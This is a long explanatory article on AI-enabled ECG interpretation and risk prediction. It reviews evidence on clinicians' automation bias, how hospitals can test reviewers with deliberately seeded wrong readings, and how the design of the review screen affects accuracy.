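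The researchers used a second, generative model to find which ECG features raised this model's predicted risk. They identified a previously undescribed slurring at the end of the R wave, the upward part of the QRS complex, in lead aVL. A cardiologist can check for the slurring, but finding it would not confirm that the patient's risk is 7%, and the mechanism behind the slurring is unknown. Its absence would not refute the score either, since the network may have responded to something else.

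Results in this field vary widely. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography for Prediction of Sudden Cardiac Death*, a scoping review, includes a study of 140 patients with an AUC of 0.94 and one of 2,559 patients with an AUC of 0.66. These scores are not directly comparable because the studies covered different diseases and periods. Small studies are also more likely to produce misleadingly high scores by chance.

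### What the reviewer can still do

The reviewer's first job is to check that the patient belongs to the population on which the developers tested the model. A pacemaker, a previous diagnosis of AF or a rhythm other than sinus rhythm would make an AF score meaningless, and the reviewer can find all three in the trace or the record. *Arrhythmic Risk Stratification in Non-Ischaemic Cardiomyopathy* points out that the developers of MAARS tested it only in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, although the software might still return a score for someone with another heart muscle disease. Attia and colleagues warn that they trained their network on patients whose doctors had a reason to order an ECG, and that it needs further calibration before anyone uses it to screen healthy people. This check catches misuse of the model but not wrong scores for patients who fit the description, and those would make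 up most of the 196 false flags in the example.

For AF, the physician can follow up a prediction by ordering a patch, and treat the patient if AF appears. *Screening for atrial fibrillation* (2025) explains that a diagnosis requires an ECG that shows AF for at least 30 seconds. A recording without AF is harder to interpret. In BEAGLE, 585 of the 633 high-risk participants finished monitoring without a diagnosis of AF. The AI had flagged some of them wrongly, and others may have had AF a month later. Attia and colleagues cite studies of stroke patients in which up to 48 hours of monitoring found AF in 2.4% to 13.9%, while implanted recorders had found it in 30% after three years. The clinic therefore needs a rule for when to repeat the monitoring and when to stop.

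Monitoring only flagged patients also does not help patients the model misses. *Clinical and Echocardiographic Factors Associated With AI‐Estimated Atrial Fibrillation Likelihood* examines why some people with documented intermittent AF receive a low score. A physician whose patient has palpitations should order a monitor regardless of the score.

No equivalent test can confirm a prediction of sudden death. A monitor may record short runs of ventricular tachycardia, and imaging may show a scar, but a normal result leaves the risk uncertain. A cardiologist can use the score as a reason for a fuller assessment, then decide about a defibrillator based on its findings.

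A clinic that accepts the vendor's default cut-off lets the vendor decide how many patients to monitor. Attia and colleagues suggest a more sensitive cut-off after a stroke, where a low score could spare a patient monitoring, and a more specific one for healthy people. In the example of 1,000 patients a month, a clinic with 60 patches a month could use the stricter cut-off, but the looser one would require 212 patches. A looser cut-off misses fewer cases but produces more false flags, and changing the cut-off does not make the model better at telling patients apart.

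Finally, the physician can wait for a diagnosis of AF rather than treat on the score alone. Attia and colleagues cite large randomized trials in which anticoagulants increased bleeding and brought no benefit to patients with unexplained strokes and no diagnosis of AF. A score might identify a subgroup who would benefit, but that would need its own trial. Waiting protects wrongly flagged patients from unnecessary drugs, but a patient with a correct flag could have a stroke before any monitor records AF, and no review step can prevent that.

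The software can also flag patients from ECGs that doctors ordered for unrelated reasons, such as a check before surgery. The physicians in Stockholm asked whether patients should consent to such predictions, and what a doctor should disclose when no action is clearly called for. A hospital can settle this before it turns on the software, for instance by showing a sudden death risk score only to a cardiology clinic that can offer further tests.

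### How physicians respond to risk alerts

None of the physicians whom Allgårdh and colleagues interviewed had used such software, so their answers describe expectations. Several worried that colleagues would rely on it too much. But one wanted "more solid evidence than relying on an AI that suggests atrial fibrillation", although the AI's answer alone might be enough for some other conditions.

In a randomized trial at the Mayo Clinic, Yao, Rushlow and colleagues (2021) gave half of 120 primary care teams the results of a network that estimates from the ECG whether a patient has a low ejection fraction. An ultrasound scan of the heart can confirm or rule this out. Doctors who saw a positive result had the patient scanned in 49.6% of cases, compared with 38.1% for similar patients whose doctors did not see the result. Among all patients, 2.1% were diagnosed with a low ejection fraction when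 doctors had the results, compared with 1.6% when they did not. About half of the patients whose doctors saw a positive result still had no scan. Some doctors may have had good reasons, such as a recent scan or a patient too frail to benefit. If doctors ordered a monitor for half of the 212 flagged patients in the AF example and chose no better than chance, only about eight of the 16 correctly flagged patients would get one.

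The best evidence that an alert can save lives comes from a trial in Taiwan and concerns death from any cause, not arrhythmia. *Reimagining cardiac care with AI, LLMs, blockchain, and metaverse* describes the trial (Lin and colleagues, 2024, *Nature Medicine*) as pragmatic, multicentre and randomized. It involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Physicians in the intervention group received an AI report on the ECG and a warning if it indicated a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of their patients had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The true effect could plausibly range from a 30% reduction in the risk of death to almost none.

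The benefit was mainly in patients with high-risk ECGs, who also received more intensive care if their physicians got the alert. Among these patients, 0.2% of the intervention group and 2.4% of the control group died of cardiac causes. This twelvefold difference is based on very few deaths and is larger than closer attention would normally achieve, so a repeat of the trial would probably find a smaller difference.

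The physicians in Taiwan could examine the patient, order tests or arrange intensive care within hours without first deciding whether a score was correct, and they could reduce the care if the patient turned out to be well. A flag for AF, however, leads to weeks of monitoring and possibly years of anticoagulants, and a flag for sudden death could lead to surgery. The Taiwanese result therefore supports using alerts to prompt early examination of hospital patients, but it does not show that AF or sudden death scores would save lives.

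## Testing reviewers with deliberately wrong readings

A hospital can test its reviewers by deliberately showing them wrong readings, called seeded errors, and recording how many they correct. For example, it can print "atrial fibrillation" above a trace of sinus rhythm. This gives the hospital an uncorrected-error rate for the errors it chose, without waiting for the software to make enough mistakes of its own. The test is possible because the correct reading of the trace is known, whereas nobody can tell at the time whether a risk score is wrong.

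For predictions, the method can test only whether reviewers notice misuse. For instance, a hospital could display an AF score for a patient with a pacemaker and check whether the reviewer realises that the score does not apply.

### Reading the same trace three ways

In the full version of the experiment, clinicians read each ECG with no automated reading, with a correct one and with a wrong one. Researchers measure the software's benefit as the rise in accuracy from no reading to a correct reading, and its harm as the fall from no reading to a wrong reading. Without the ECGs read unaided, they cannot tell whether a clinician who made an error followed the software or would have misread the ECG anyway.

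Average accuracy can hide the harm. Suppose clinicians read 100 ECGs, and the software is right about 90 of them. These numbers are hypothetical.

| | ECGs | Clinicians right without software | Clinicians right with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software right | 90 | 72 | 86 |
| Software wrong | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 90 |

Average accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, which benefits patients as a group. But the clinicians' accuracy halves on the ten ECGs that the software misread, and reviewers are there to catch such errors.

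The average also depends on how many errors the researchers plant. If the same clinicians saw wrong readings on half of the ECGs, their accuracy with the software would be about 68%, and the software would seem to make them worse. Results from a seeded test are therefore meaningful only when researchers report them separately for right and wrong readings.

### Recent tests of neural networks

No ECG experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have deliberately shown reviewers wrong readings from a neural network. The closest experiment tested MyoECG, a network that looks for cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. In *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (2026), six readers judged 403 ECGs without and then with the network's help, making 2,418 pairs of decisions. The decision changed from wrong to right in 317 pairs and from right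 to wrong in 100.

All six readers made more helpful changes than harmful ones, but there was still about one harmful change for every three helpful ones. These totals don't give an uncorrected-error rate, because they don't separate the cases in which the network was wrong. They also leave out readers who were wrong at first and stayed wrong because the network agreed with them. Some decisions would have changed in each direction even if the readers had reread the same ECGs without the network.

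Other recent studies compare clinicians with a network rather than testing clinicians who use one. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence-powered smartphone application in the UK clinical settings*, healthcare professionals reading alone recognised AF in 65 of 76 readings, atrial flutter in 42 and complete heart block in 48, while the app got all of them right. Because the app made no mistakes, the test could not have shown how professionals handle them, even if they had seen its answers.

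The SGEM (2026), a blog that appraises emergency medicine research, discusses a similar comparison for heart attacks. Emergency physicians and cardiologists were each right about 66% of the time, while the network was right 88.9% of the time. The blog points out that the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous ECGs and made half of them true heart attacks, so these accuracies might not hold in an ordinary emergency department.

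A preprint, *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* (2026), describes a study in which one emergency department used an AI reader on alternating days. This design tests the software under real working conditions, but researchers have to wait for it to make errors, and it may make too few for them to measure how staff respond.

### What mammography adds

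Radiologists have taken the kind of test that is missing for ECG networks. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms, X-rays of the breast, on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which would have encouraged the radiologists to trust the system. Of the next 40, the researchers deliberately made 12 wrong.

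| Experience | Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced group did much better than the others but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

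The drop probably overstates the effect of the suggestions, because the radiologists never rated the images unaided and would have got some wrong anyway. The most experienced group was also small, with only five members. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large the harm is.

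A newer experiment includes the missing condition. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, radiologists read mammograms unaided, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps that highlight parts of the image, with at least a month between sessions. The investigators shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling them. Errors that small are plausible, as real software errors often are. The ECG equivalent would be labeling AF as atrial flutter rather than asystole.

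ECG reviewers might resist wrong readings better than these radiologists did, because they can look for P waves and measure intervals, while a suspicion rating depends partly on judgement. But they might trust a neural network more than an older program because the network is usually right. Only a test that plants wrong readings in a neural network's ECG output would settle this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which researchers already planted errors in a language model's advice to physicians trained in AI.

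### Residents and the older ECG programs

The studies of wrong computer readings of ECGs used older programs and mostly tested junior doctors. In a randomized crossover trial, *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) tested 30 residents (doctors in hospital training) on 23 ECGs. Each resident worked both with and without the computer's interpretation.

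Residents identified 55.4% of the findings correctly with the computer's reading, compared with 48.9% without it. Their accuracy rose by 15 percentage points where the computer was right and fell by about eight where it was wrong, though the fall could have been due to chance.

The trial gives stronger evidence of automation bias in how often the residents made the same mistake as the computer. They did so 67.7% of the time when they could see its interpretation and 34.6% when they could not. Seeing the wrong interpretation therefore explains about half of their agreement with it when it was shown. A hospital that counted only how often its reviewers agreed with wrong readings would attribute all of that agreement to automation bias, including mistakes the reviewers would have made on their own.

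A wrong reading can also harm treatment when the diagnosis seems unaffected. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave 105 residents a short case description and one ECG. The residents took handouts from a concealed stack. Some handouts had a computer reading that wrongly reported acute ischaemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and the others had none.

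The wrong reading had no significant effect on how the residents interpreted the ECG. But 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow through a blocked artery, compared with 10% of the others. Even among residents who had themselves diagnosed ischaemia, the figures were 54% and 25%. Perhaps the printed reading made them more certain of a diagnosis they had already made.

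The study used only one ECG, so it cannot show how often this happens, and it was not about heart rhythm. But the same thing could happen with AF. Two physicians might both write "possible AF" on the report, but the one who saw the software's AF label might be more willing to start anticoagulants. A test that records only the diagnosis would not detect this difference.

### Nine thousand readings in Brno

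The most detailed seeded experiment on ECGs took place at University Hospital Brno in the Czech Republic. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), Novotny, Bond and colleagues asked 30 fellows (doctors in specialist training) to read the same 100 ECGs three times, for a total of 9,000 readings. Half were training in cardiology and half in other fields, such as oncology and gastroenterology. Of the 100 ECGs, 12 showed AF or flutter, 11 showed heart block and 11 were normal. Life-threatening conditions appeared in 23 of the 100.

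In one round, the printouts had no diagnosis. In another, each printout had one diagnosis, and the fellows either confirmed it or wrote their own. The researchers had deliberately made this diagnosis wrong for half of the ECGs. In the last round, the fellows chose from four diagnoses, which always included the correct one. The rounds were four weeks apart, and the fellows received no feedback until the end.

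| Single diagnosis on the printout | Cardiology fellows who agreed | Other fellows who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| Wrong | 30.7% | 42.3% |

The fellows from other fields accepted more of the wrong diagnoses, but with 15 fellows in each group, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The cardiology fellows were more accurate overall, but the groups did equally well when the printout gave the correct diagnosis, so cardiology training mattered most when it didn't.

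More experienced physicians do not always disagree with the software more often. At Cedars-Sinai, Chiu and colleagues found that physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of automated reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with over 36 years changed 28.4%. These figures include changes of wording.

Bond and colleagues (2018), in *Automation bias in medicine*, analysed the same 9,000 readings and report that showing readers a wrong diagnosis lowered accuracy by 43% among cardiology fellows and 59% among the other readers. These drops are probably measured from accuracy with a correct diagnosis, not from unaided accuracy. In Novotny's statistical model, compared with a wrong diagnosis, the odds of a right answer were about 1.4 times as high with no diagnosis and almost 11 times as high with a correct one. Much of the drop may therefore reflect the loss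 of correct help rather than harm from the wrong diagnosis.

The fellows also failed to confirm 10% to 13% of the correct diagnoses. This matters more in routine care, where most readings are right. If the software were wrong 9% of the time, as it was for AF and flutter in the Swedish clinics, 90 of every 1,000 readings would be wrong. Cardiology fellows who behaved as they did in Brno would accept 28 of those and reject 95 of the 910 right ones. Some of the rejections in Brno may only have been differences in detail. The high share of wrong diagnoses in the experiment may also have made the fellows unusually suspicious. If so, in routine care they would accept a larger share of the wrong readings and reject a smaller share of the right ones.

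### Confidence and the list of four diagnoses

In Brno, reviewers' confidence was a poor guide to which readings needed a second opinion. On a scale from 1 to 10, cardiology fellows rated their confidence in correct readings at 8.40 on average when the printed diagnosis was correct and at 7.76 when it was wrong. Some fellows evidently sensed a conflict, but the difference is small.

Without a printed diagnosis, the correlation between readers' confidence and accuracy was about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. With a wrong diagnosis, it fell to 0.12 for cardiology fellows, their lowest figure, and to 0.15 for the others. The others' lowest figure was 0.12, when the printed diagnosis was correct. Cardiology fellows were also more confident than the others when their answers were dangerously wrong, so sending only low-confidence readings to a second reader would have missed some of the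 worst mistakes.

The fellows did better with four diagnoses than with none. With four, their odds of a right answer were 4.43 times as high as with a single wrong diagnosis. Novotny and colleagues suggest that a list makes readers compare the possibilities and keeps them from fixing on one.

Three features of the experiment may explain part of the improvement. The list always contained the right answer, which no real program can guarantee. The fellows only had to recognise that answer, and a random guess would have been right a quarter of the time. They had also read the same ECGs twice before, though without feedback. A fairer test would sometimes leave the correct diagnosis off the list and count how often readers wrote it in.

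### The study of 892 health workers

*Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals* (Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2023), a much larger study, shows how an average can mislead. It recruited 892 people, from medical students and nurses to cardiology fellows. Each participant read 30 ECGs twice, first with a short clinical statement and then with the computer's report as well.

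When participants had the report, their accuracy improved by 15.1% and they took 52 seconds less per ECG. Medical students improved most (19.9%) and cardiology fellows least (10.9%).

The computer's report always came with the second reading, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The researchers did not deliberately insert wrong readings, and the 15.1% figure combines ECGs that the program read correctly with any that it misread. Participants may have saved time because the report answered their questions quickly, or because they checked the trace less carefully. A clinic can cite the study as evidence that automated readings help a wide range of staff, but not that its own reviewers catch errors.

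### When experts disagree on the right answer

Whether a seeded error is wrong depends on expert judgement, and experts can disagree. The clearest example comes from SAFER, a British programme that screens people aged 65 or over for AF. In its feasibility study, 2,141 people recorded 30-second, single-lead ECGs at home with a handheld device. Software and then a nurse picked out the people who might have AF, and two highly experienced cardiologists independently reviewed 190 of them.

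In *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation*, Hibbitt, Brimicombe and colleagues (2024) report that one cardiologist diagnosed AF in 72 people and the other in 50. Both diagnosed AF in only 44. In 31 people, one diagnosed AF and the other ruled it out. In another 33, one could not exclude AF while the other gave a definite answer.

To see how this could affect a seeded test, suppose the software had reported AF in all 190 people. If the diagnoses of the cardiologist who found 72 cases count as correct, 87 people did not have AF, and the other cardiologist would have left the false report uncorrected in five of them (6%). If the other cardiologist's diagnoses count as correct, 130 people did not have AF, and the first cardiologist would have left 26 false reports uncorrected (20%). So an experienced reader could appear to miss a fifth of the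 software's errors without being influenced by the software.

The cardiologists agreed on 88% of individual ECGs of adequate quality but on 63% of poor ones. They gave the same overall diagnosis for 80% of people with at least 67 adequate recordings, compared with 53% of people with fewer. They also had not always looked at the same evidence, as one labelled 1,996 of the recordings and the other 4,411.

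Twelve-lead ECGs are easier to agree on. In the English trial that tested general practitioners and software, the cardiologists disagreed on seven of 2,592 ECGs, although most of the trial's ECGs were normal and almost none of the SAFER recordings were. Hibbitt and colleagues cite an analysis of 15 cardiologists in which pairs agreed on 69% of single-lead recordings.

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows that a study's conclusion can depend on which reference labels it uses. In the study, 51 Hungarian high school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI that was wrong on 15 of them. The AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the labels in the public database that supplied the images. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the same images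 without seeing those labels and judged 23 of the 50 too uncertain to classify. On the remaining 27, the improvement was smaller (78.4% to 80.8%) and could have been due to chance. Most of the apparent benefit had come from the images that the panel found uncertain.

Students reading knee X-rays reveal little about how physicians read ECGs, and the panel members often disagreed with each other. But a hospital would have the same problem if it used diagnoses from its own ECG archive as the correct answers, because some of those diagnoses are automated readings that nobody corrected.

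### Choosing the test ECGs

A hospital that wants to test its own reviewers should start with errors its software has made. An invented error, such as "atrial fibrillation" above an obviously regular trace with clear P waves, may be too easy to catch. Real errors tend to occur on difficult traces, such as sinus rhythm with extra beats, a paced rhythm or a recording distorted by movement. Lindow and colleagues found that the Swedish program reported false atrial flutter more often than false AF, so a test that covered only AF would have left out the more common error.

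The test should also include both false findings and missed findings. Kraik and colleagues found false findings in 57% of the ECGs that their device had misread and missed findings in 58%, and some ECGs had both. To seed a missed finding, the hospital removes a true diagnosis from the automated reading, for example by printing "sinus rhythm" above a trace of AF.

The physicians interviewed by Allgårdh and colleagues doubted that results from controlled studies would hold in practice. The researchers recommend testing across different ECG machines, uneven signal quality, misplaced electrodes and uncommon conditions. A hospital can't include enough examples of all of these in its test of reviewers, so it could prioritize the errors most common in its archive and those that would do the most harm, such as a missed complete heart block.

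In long recordings, the hospital can leave a run of ventricular tachycardia off the list of flagged episodes and see whether the physician finds it. If the service shows physicians only the flagged strips, they cannot find it, and the uncorrected-error rate for such misses will be 100%. The hospital would then need to change how it selects strips, because more training could not help.

Before the test, at least three experts should diagnose each ECG independently, without seeing the automated reading. If they disagree, the hospital can leave that ECG out of the main score, but some disputed ECGs are worth scoring separately, because excluding them all makes the test easier than real work. For single-lead recordings, a 12-lead ECG taken at the same time is a better reference. Hibbitt and colleagues cite a hospital study in which two senior cardiologists, with a third to settle disagreements,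 read single-lead recordings and detected 98% of the AF visible on simultaneous 12-lead ECGs.

### How many errors to plant

The number of seeded errors determines how precise the result is. If one reviewer sees 20 and leaves six uncorrected, the measured rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 52%. If ten reviewers together leave 60 of 200 uncorrected, the range narrows to about 24% to 37%. The actual range is somewhat wider, because all ten can miss the error on the same very deceptive trace.

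A reviewer who catches all 20 wrong readings could still leave as many as 14% of such errors uncorrected in the long run. To show with reasonable confidence that fewer than 5% of dangerous errors go uncorrected, the hospital would need about 60 attempts without a miss.

The hospital also needs about 80 readings in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% unaided to 60% with a wrong reading. It needs more if all the readings come from the same few reviewers or traces.

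Reviewers who read the same ECG three times may remember it, which is why the researchers in Brno waited four weeks between rounds. A hospital can avoid the wait by dividing both the ECGs and the reviewers into three groups:

| | ECG set A | ECG set B | ECG set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer group 1 | No reading | Correct reading | Wrong reading |
| Reviewer group 2 | Correct reading | Wrong reading | No reading |
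| Reviewer group 3 | Wrong reading | No reading | Correct reading |

Each reviewer then reads ECGs in every condition, and each ECG appears in every condition, but no reviewer sees the same ECG twice. With nine reviewers and 20 ECGs per set, each condition has 180 readings.

Half of the automated readings in this layout are wrong, so reviewers would soon stop trusting them. The hospital can lower this share by adding ordinary ECGs with correct readings. If it adds 120, each reviewer sees 160 automated readings, of which 20 (12.5%) are wrong. At a minute per ECG, the whole test takes each reviewer three hours, which the hospital can spread over several sessions. A busy service might accept a higher share of errors to save time, but its reviewers would then probably be more alert than usual, and the test would underestimate their uncorrected-error rate.

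### Keeping the test blind and safe

Reviewers should know that they are taking a test and that some of the automated readings may be wrong, as some are in daily work, but not how many or which ones. They should use their normal screen, have the usual patient information and work at their usual pace. The Brno fellows had no patient histories and no time limit, so their results may not match what they would do during a busy shift.

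The test should use only past patients' ECGs, with names removed, and the hospital should run it in a separate copy of its reporting system. Planting errors in the live system might give a more realistic result, but a false diagnosis could end up in a real patient's record.

The people who score the answers should not know which automated reading the reviewer saw. Otherwise, a scorer might judge a vague answer more leniently because they know the reviewer was misled.

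### Scoring what reviewers do

Novotny and colleagues graded each answer as correct, almost correct, incorrect or dangerously incorrect. Dangerously incorrect answers were those that could deny a patient urgent treatment or lead to unnecessary treatment. A local test can use the same grades, but when the automated reading is wrong, the scorers should also record whether the reviewer corrected it, left it unchanged or replaced it with a different mistake. For example, if a physician changes a false "atrial flutter" to a false "atrial fibrillation", the patient may still receive an unnecessary anticoagulant.

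The hospital also has to count the correct readings that reviewers change to wrong ones, because a reviewer who rejected every automated reading would catch every error. The next table compares two hypothetical reviewers on 1,000 automated readings, of which 90 are wrong. It assumes that any wrong reading a reviewer changes becomes correct.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings left uncorrected | 30% of 90 = 27 | 10% of 90 = 9 |
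| Correct readings made wrong | 2% of 910 = 18 | 8% of 910 = 73 |
| Wrong final reports | 45 | 82 |

Reviewer B leaves 18 fewer of the software's errors uncorrected than Reviewer A but signs almost twice as many wrong reports, because B also changes 55 more correct readings to wrong ones. B could still be the safer reviewer, since 18 missed cases of ventricular tachycardia could do more harm than 55 mistaken labels for harmless extra beats. The hospital should therefore report dangerous errors separately.

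For each ECG, the reviewer should also state what they would do next, such as start an anticoagulant, order a monitor or do nothing. The scorers can then compare treatment choices with and without the wrong reading, as Southern and Arnsten did.

These results are a better measure of the service than of any one reviewer. If two reviewers each saw 20 seeded errors, and one left four uncorrected while the other left eight, the difference could easily be due to chance. The hospital would need many more readings for each reviewer before using such scores to decide who may overread alone.

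## Arranging the review screen so that the clinician judges first

Reviewers who fail to correct wrong readings planted in a test may do better with a different screen. An ECG machine usually prints its diagnosis above the trace, so the clinician reads "atrial fibrillation" before looking for a P wave. A hospital could hide the diagnosis until the clinician has entered their own. Whether that helps depends on the rest of the screen, and researchers have tested some parts of it much better than others.

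### When the diagnosis appears

The most direct test comes from the University of Würzburg in Germany. Grundgeiger, Maurer and colleagues (2026) asked 58 physicians, mostly early in their careers, to read ECGs under five conditions. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that the researchers filed their plan before they collected data. In one condition, the physicians saw only the trace. In the other four they also received a diagnosis, either at once or after a first look at the bare trace, and either with or without marks on the relevant parts of the trace. These results come from OwnYourAI's *AI-Supported Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, a software vendor's summary of the paper:

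| What the physician saw | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trace only | 57% | 85 seconds |
| Diagnosis at once | 75% | 86 seconds |
| Diagnosis and marks at once | 76% | 101 seconds |
| Trace first, then diagnosis | 70% | 57 seconds |
| Trace first, then diagnosis and marks | 78% | 65 seconds |

Physicians did better with any of the four kinds of support than with the trace alone. They did best when they looked at the trace first and then saw a diagnosis with marks. When the diagnosis came without marks, however, physicians who looked first did worse than those who saw the diagnosis immediately.

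The software's diagnoses were always correct, which probably explains that result. A physician who copied every diagnosis would have scored 100%, and one who stuck to a mistaken first impression lost points. Looking first might protect physicians when the software is wrong, but this experiment could measure only how much it lowers their scores when the software is right.

That cost can be large. Suppose the software is wrong 9% of the time, as it was for AF and flutter in the Swedish clinics, and looking first lowers accuracy by five points on the other 91%:

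- Accuracy lost on correct readings: 91% × 5 points = 4.6 points overall
- Gain needed on wrong readings to make up for it: 4.6 ÷ 9% = about 51 points

Even the non-cardiology fellows in Brno accepted only 42% of the wrong diagnoses, so a gain of 51 points may not be possible. With marks, the score was 78% when clinicians looked first and 76% when they did not, so there was no loss to make up. These differences come from one experiment and chance may explain part of them, but they suggest that a screen that hides the diagnosis at first should show the supporting marks when it reveals the diagnosis.

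The times are harder to interpret because OwnYourAI does not specify whether the two-stage times include the first, unaided look. They may not, because it would be odd for physicians to study the trace, read a diagnosis and still finish sooner than colleagues who had only the trace. If the first look took another 85 seconds, the totals would be 142 and 150 seconds, the longest in the table. A clinic should therefore not count on the two-stage arrangement to save time.

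An Italian experiment supports showing the AI's answer at once. For *Painting the black box white* (2022), 25 residents and 19 specialists in cardiology read ECGs with a simulated AI that was right in 70% of cases. One group gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the other saw the AI's diagnosis together with the trace. The researchers later analysed these readers alongside 12 radiologists who had read knee scans, and found higher accuracy when the AI's answer was shown from the start. But the AI's advice was correct on all of the first five ECGs, which encouraged the readers to trust it. Overall accuracy also doesn't show which group accepted more of the AI's errors.

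In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professionals to mark brief disturbances in overnight sleep recordings. Some used AI from the start, and others marked the recording themselves and then used the AI to check their work. Using the AI as a later check gave more accurate counts but took longer. The main comparison used the same clinical standard that had trained the AI, so professionals who agreed with the AI tended to be rated as accurate.

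The University of Würzburg's *Clinician-AI Protocols* acknowledges that findings on timing and display partly conflict. The Würzburg team plans a follow-up experiment with more realistic cases in which the reliability of the AI support varies. Until those results appear, the argument for having the clinician judge first is mainly that it produces a recorded judgement the software has not influenced.

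### One diagnosis or several

A neural network scores every rhythm, so the vendor can display several candidates as easily as one. In the Brno study, showing a list of four diagnoses led to better results than showing a single wrong one, but the list always contained the right answer.

In *Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis* (2026), cardiologists at Ruijin Hospital in China read ECGs while seeing the five types the model rated most likely. They were more accurate than when they worked alone and took 36 seconds less on average. The study compared five suggestions with none, so it can't show whether five are better than one.

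A list of candidate rhythms could help most where two rhythms look alike, such as AF and sinus rhythm with many extra beats. A reader who sees both names has a reason to look for P waves. If the right rhythm is missing, the reader may pick the closest wrong one, so the list needs a blank field for another answer. Readers also tend to skim long lists. Two or three candidates seem reasonable for a first local test, though nobody has established the best number for ECGs.

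### Marks on the trace

Marking the relevant segments of an ECG changes where physicians look. *Tell Me or Show Me* (Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot for the Würzburg experiment that tracked physicians' eyes as they read ECGs. They spent 50% of their viewing time on the relevant segments when these were marked and 31% when they were not. But physicians who looked at the relevant segments for longer were no more accurate.

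The pilot tested marks and written diagnoses separately. The 21 of 23 physicians with usable accuracy data averaged 56% accuracy with the bare trace, 66% with marks and 80% with a correct written diagnosis. Only the difference between the bare trace and the written diagnosis was statistically clear. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest that some physicians rejected a correct diagnosis because they couldn't find the evidence for it on the trace. If so, marks work best as support for a diagnosis, which would fit the later experiment.

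Marks can also support a wrong diagnosis. If the software mistakes sinus rhythm with extra beats for AF, it may highlight the irregular intervals between QRS complexes. The mark looks convincing because the intervals really are irregular, but the P waves that rule out AF are unmarked. One anaesthetist interviewed by Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues said that a highlight "automatically adds weight" to the software's conclusion.

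The Würzburg pilot marked segments that were relevant to the correct diagnosis. A commercial product must mark segments for whatever diagnosis its network produces, usually with a method that estimates which parts of the signal influenced the output. Krishna, Lang and colleagues found that three such methods highlighted different regions of the same ECG for the same model. A buyer should ask the vendor how it produces the marks and whether anyone has compared them with the features cardiologists use. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) makes this kind of comparison by evaluating explanation methods against ECG guidelines.

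### Whether explanations expose a wrong reading

Vendors sometimes present explanations as a safeguard, reasoning that a clinician who can see why the software reached an answer will notice when the reasons are bad. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomized study of 457 American hospital clinicians published in JAMA.

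The clinicians reviewed chest X-rays and descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, not ECGs, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy fell to 61.7% when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

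Some clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. With the biased model, these maps could highlight areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning. Accuracy with the heatmaps was 63.9%, about two points higher than without them. The difference was not significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

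Later work has not settled the question. Kraft and colleagues describe an X-ray study by Prinster and colleagues (2024) in which explanations that pointed to features of the patient's image improved radiologists' accuracy more than comparisons with typical examples did. The radiologists were largely unaware of this influence. In the Italian team's later analysis, explanations did not help in some arrangements and did harm in others.

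*Effects of AI and Explainable AI in Myocardial Infarction Detection* is the registration of a randomized experiment that offers a better test for ECGs. Physicians and medical students first read ECGs unaided, then read more with AI predictions, and only some also see explanations. The experiment concerns heart attacks rather than rhythm disorders, and it has no published results yet. For now, a hospital should not accept an explanation feature as evidence that its reviewers will catch the AI's rhythm errors.

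### Whether to show the software's confidence

A confidence score could help a reviewer decide which readings need a longer look, but only if it is calibrated, meaning that readings with a score of 90% are right about 90% of the time. If a hospital finds that only 140 of 200 such readings are right, their accuracy is 70%, and reviewers who rely on the score will trust them too much. A network can rank ECGs well and still produce badly calibrated scores.

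In the sleep study, the transparent version of the AI showed its confidence, its decision threshold and explanations. When scorers used it as a later check, they identified events about 30% better than with a version that gave only its answers. Because the scorers saw all these features together, the improvement can't be attributed to the confidence display alone. Seven of the eight scorers said they would adopt the system with at most minor changes.

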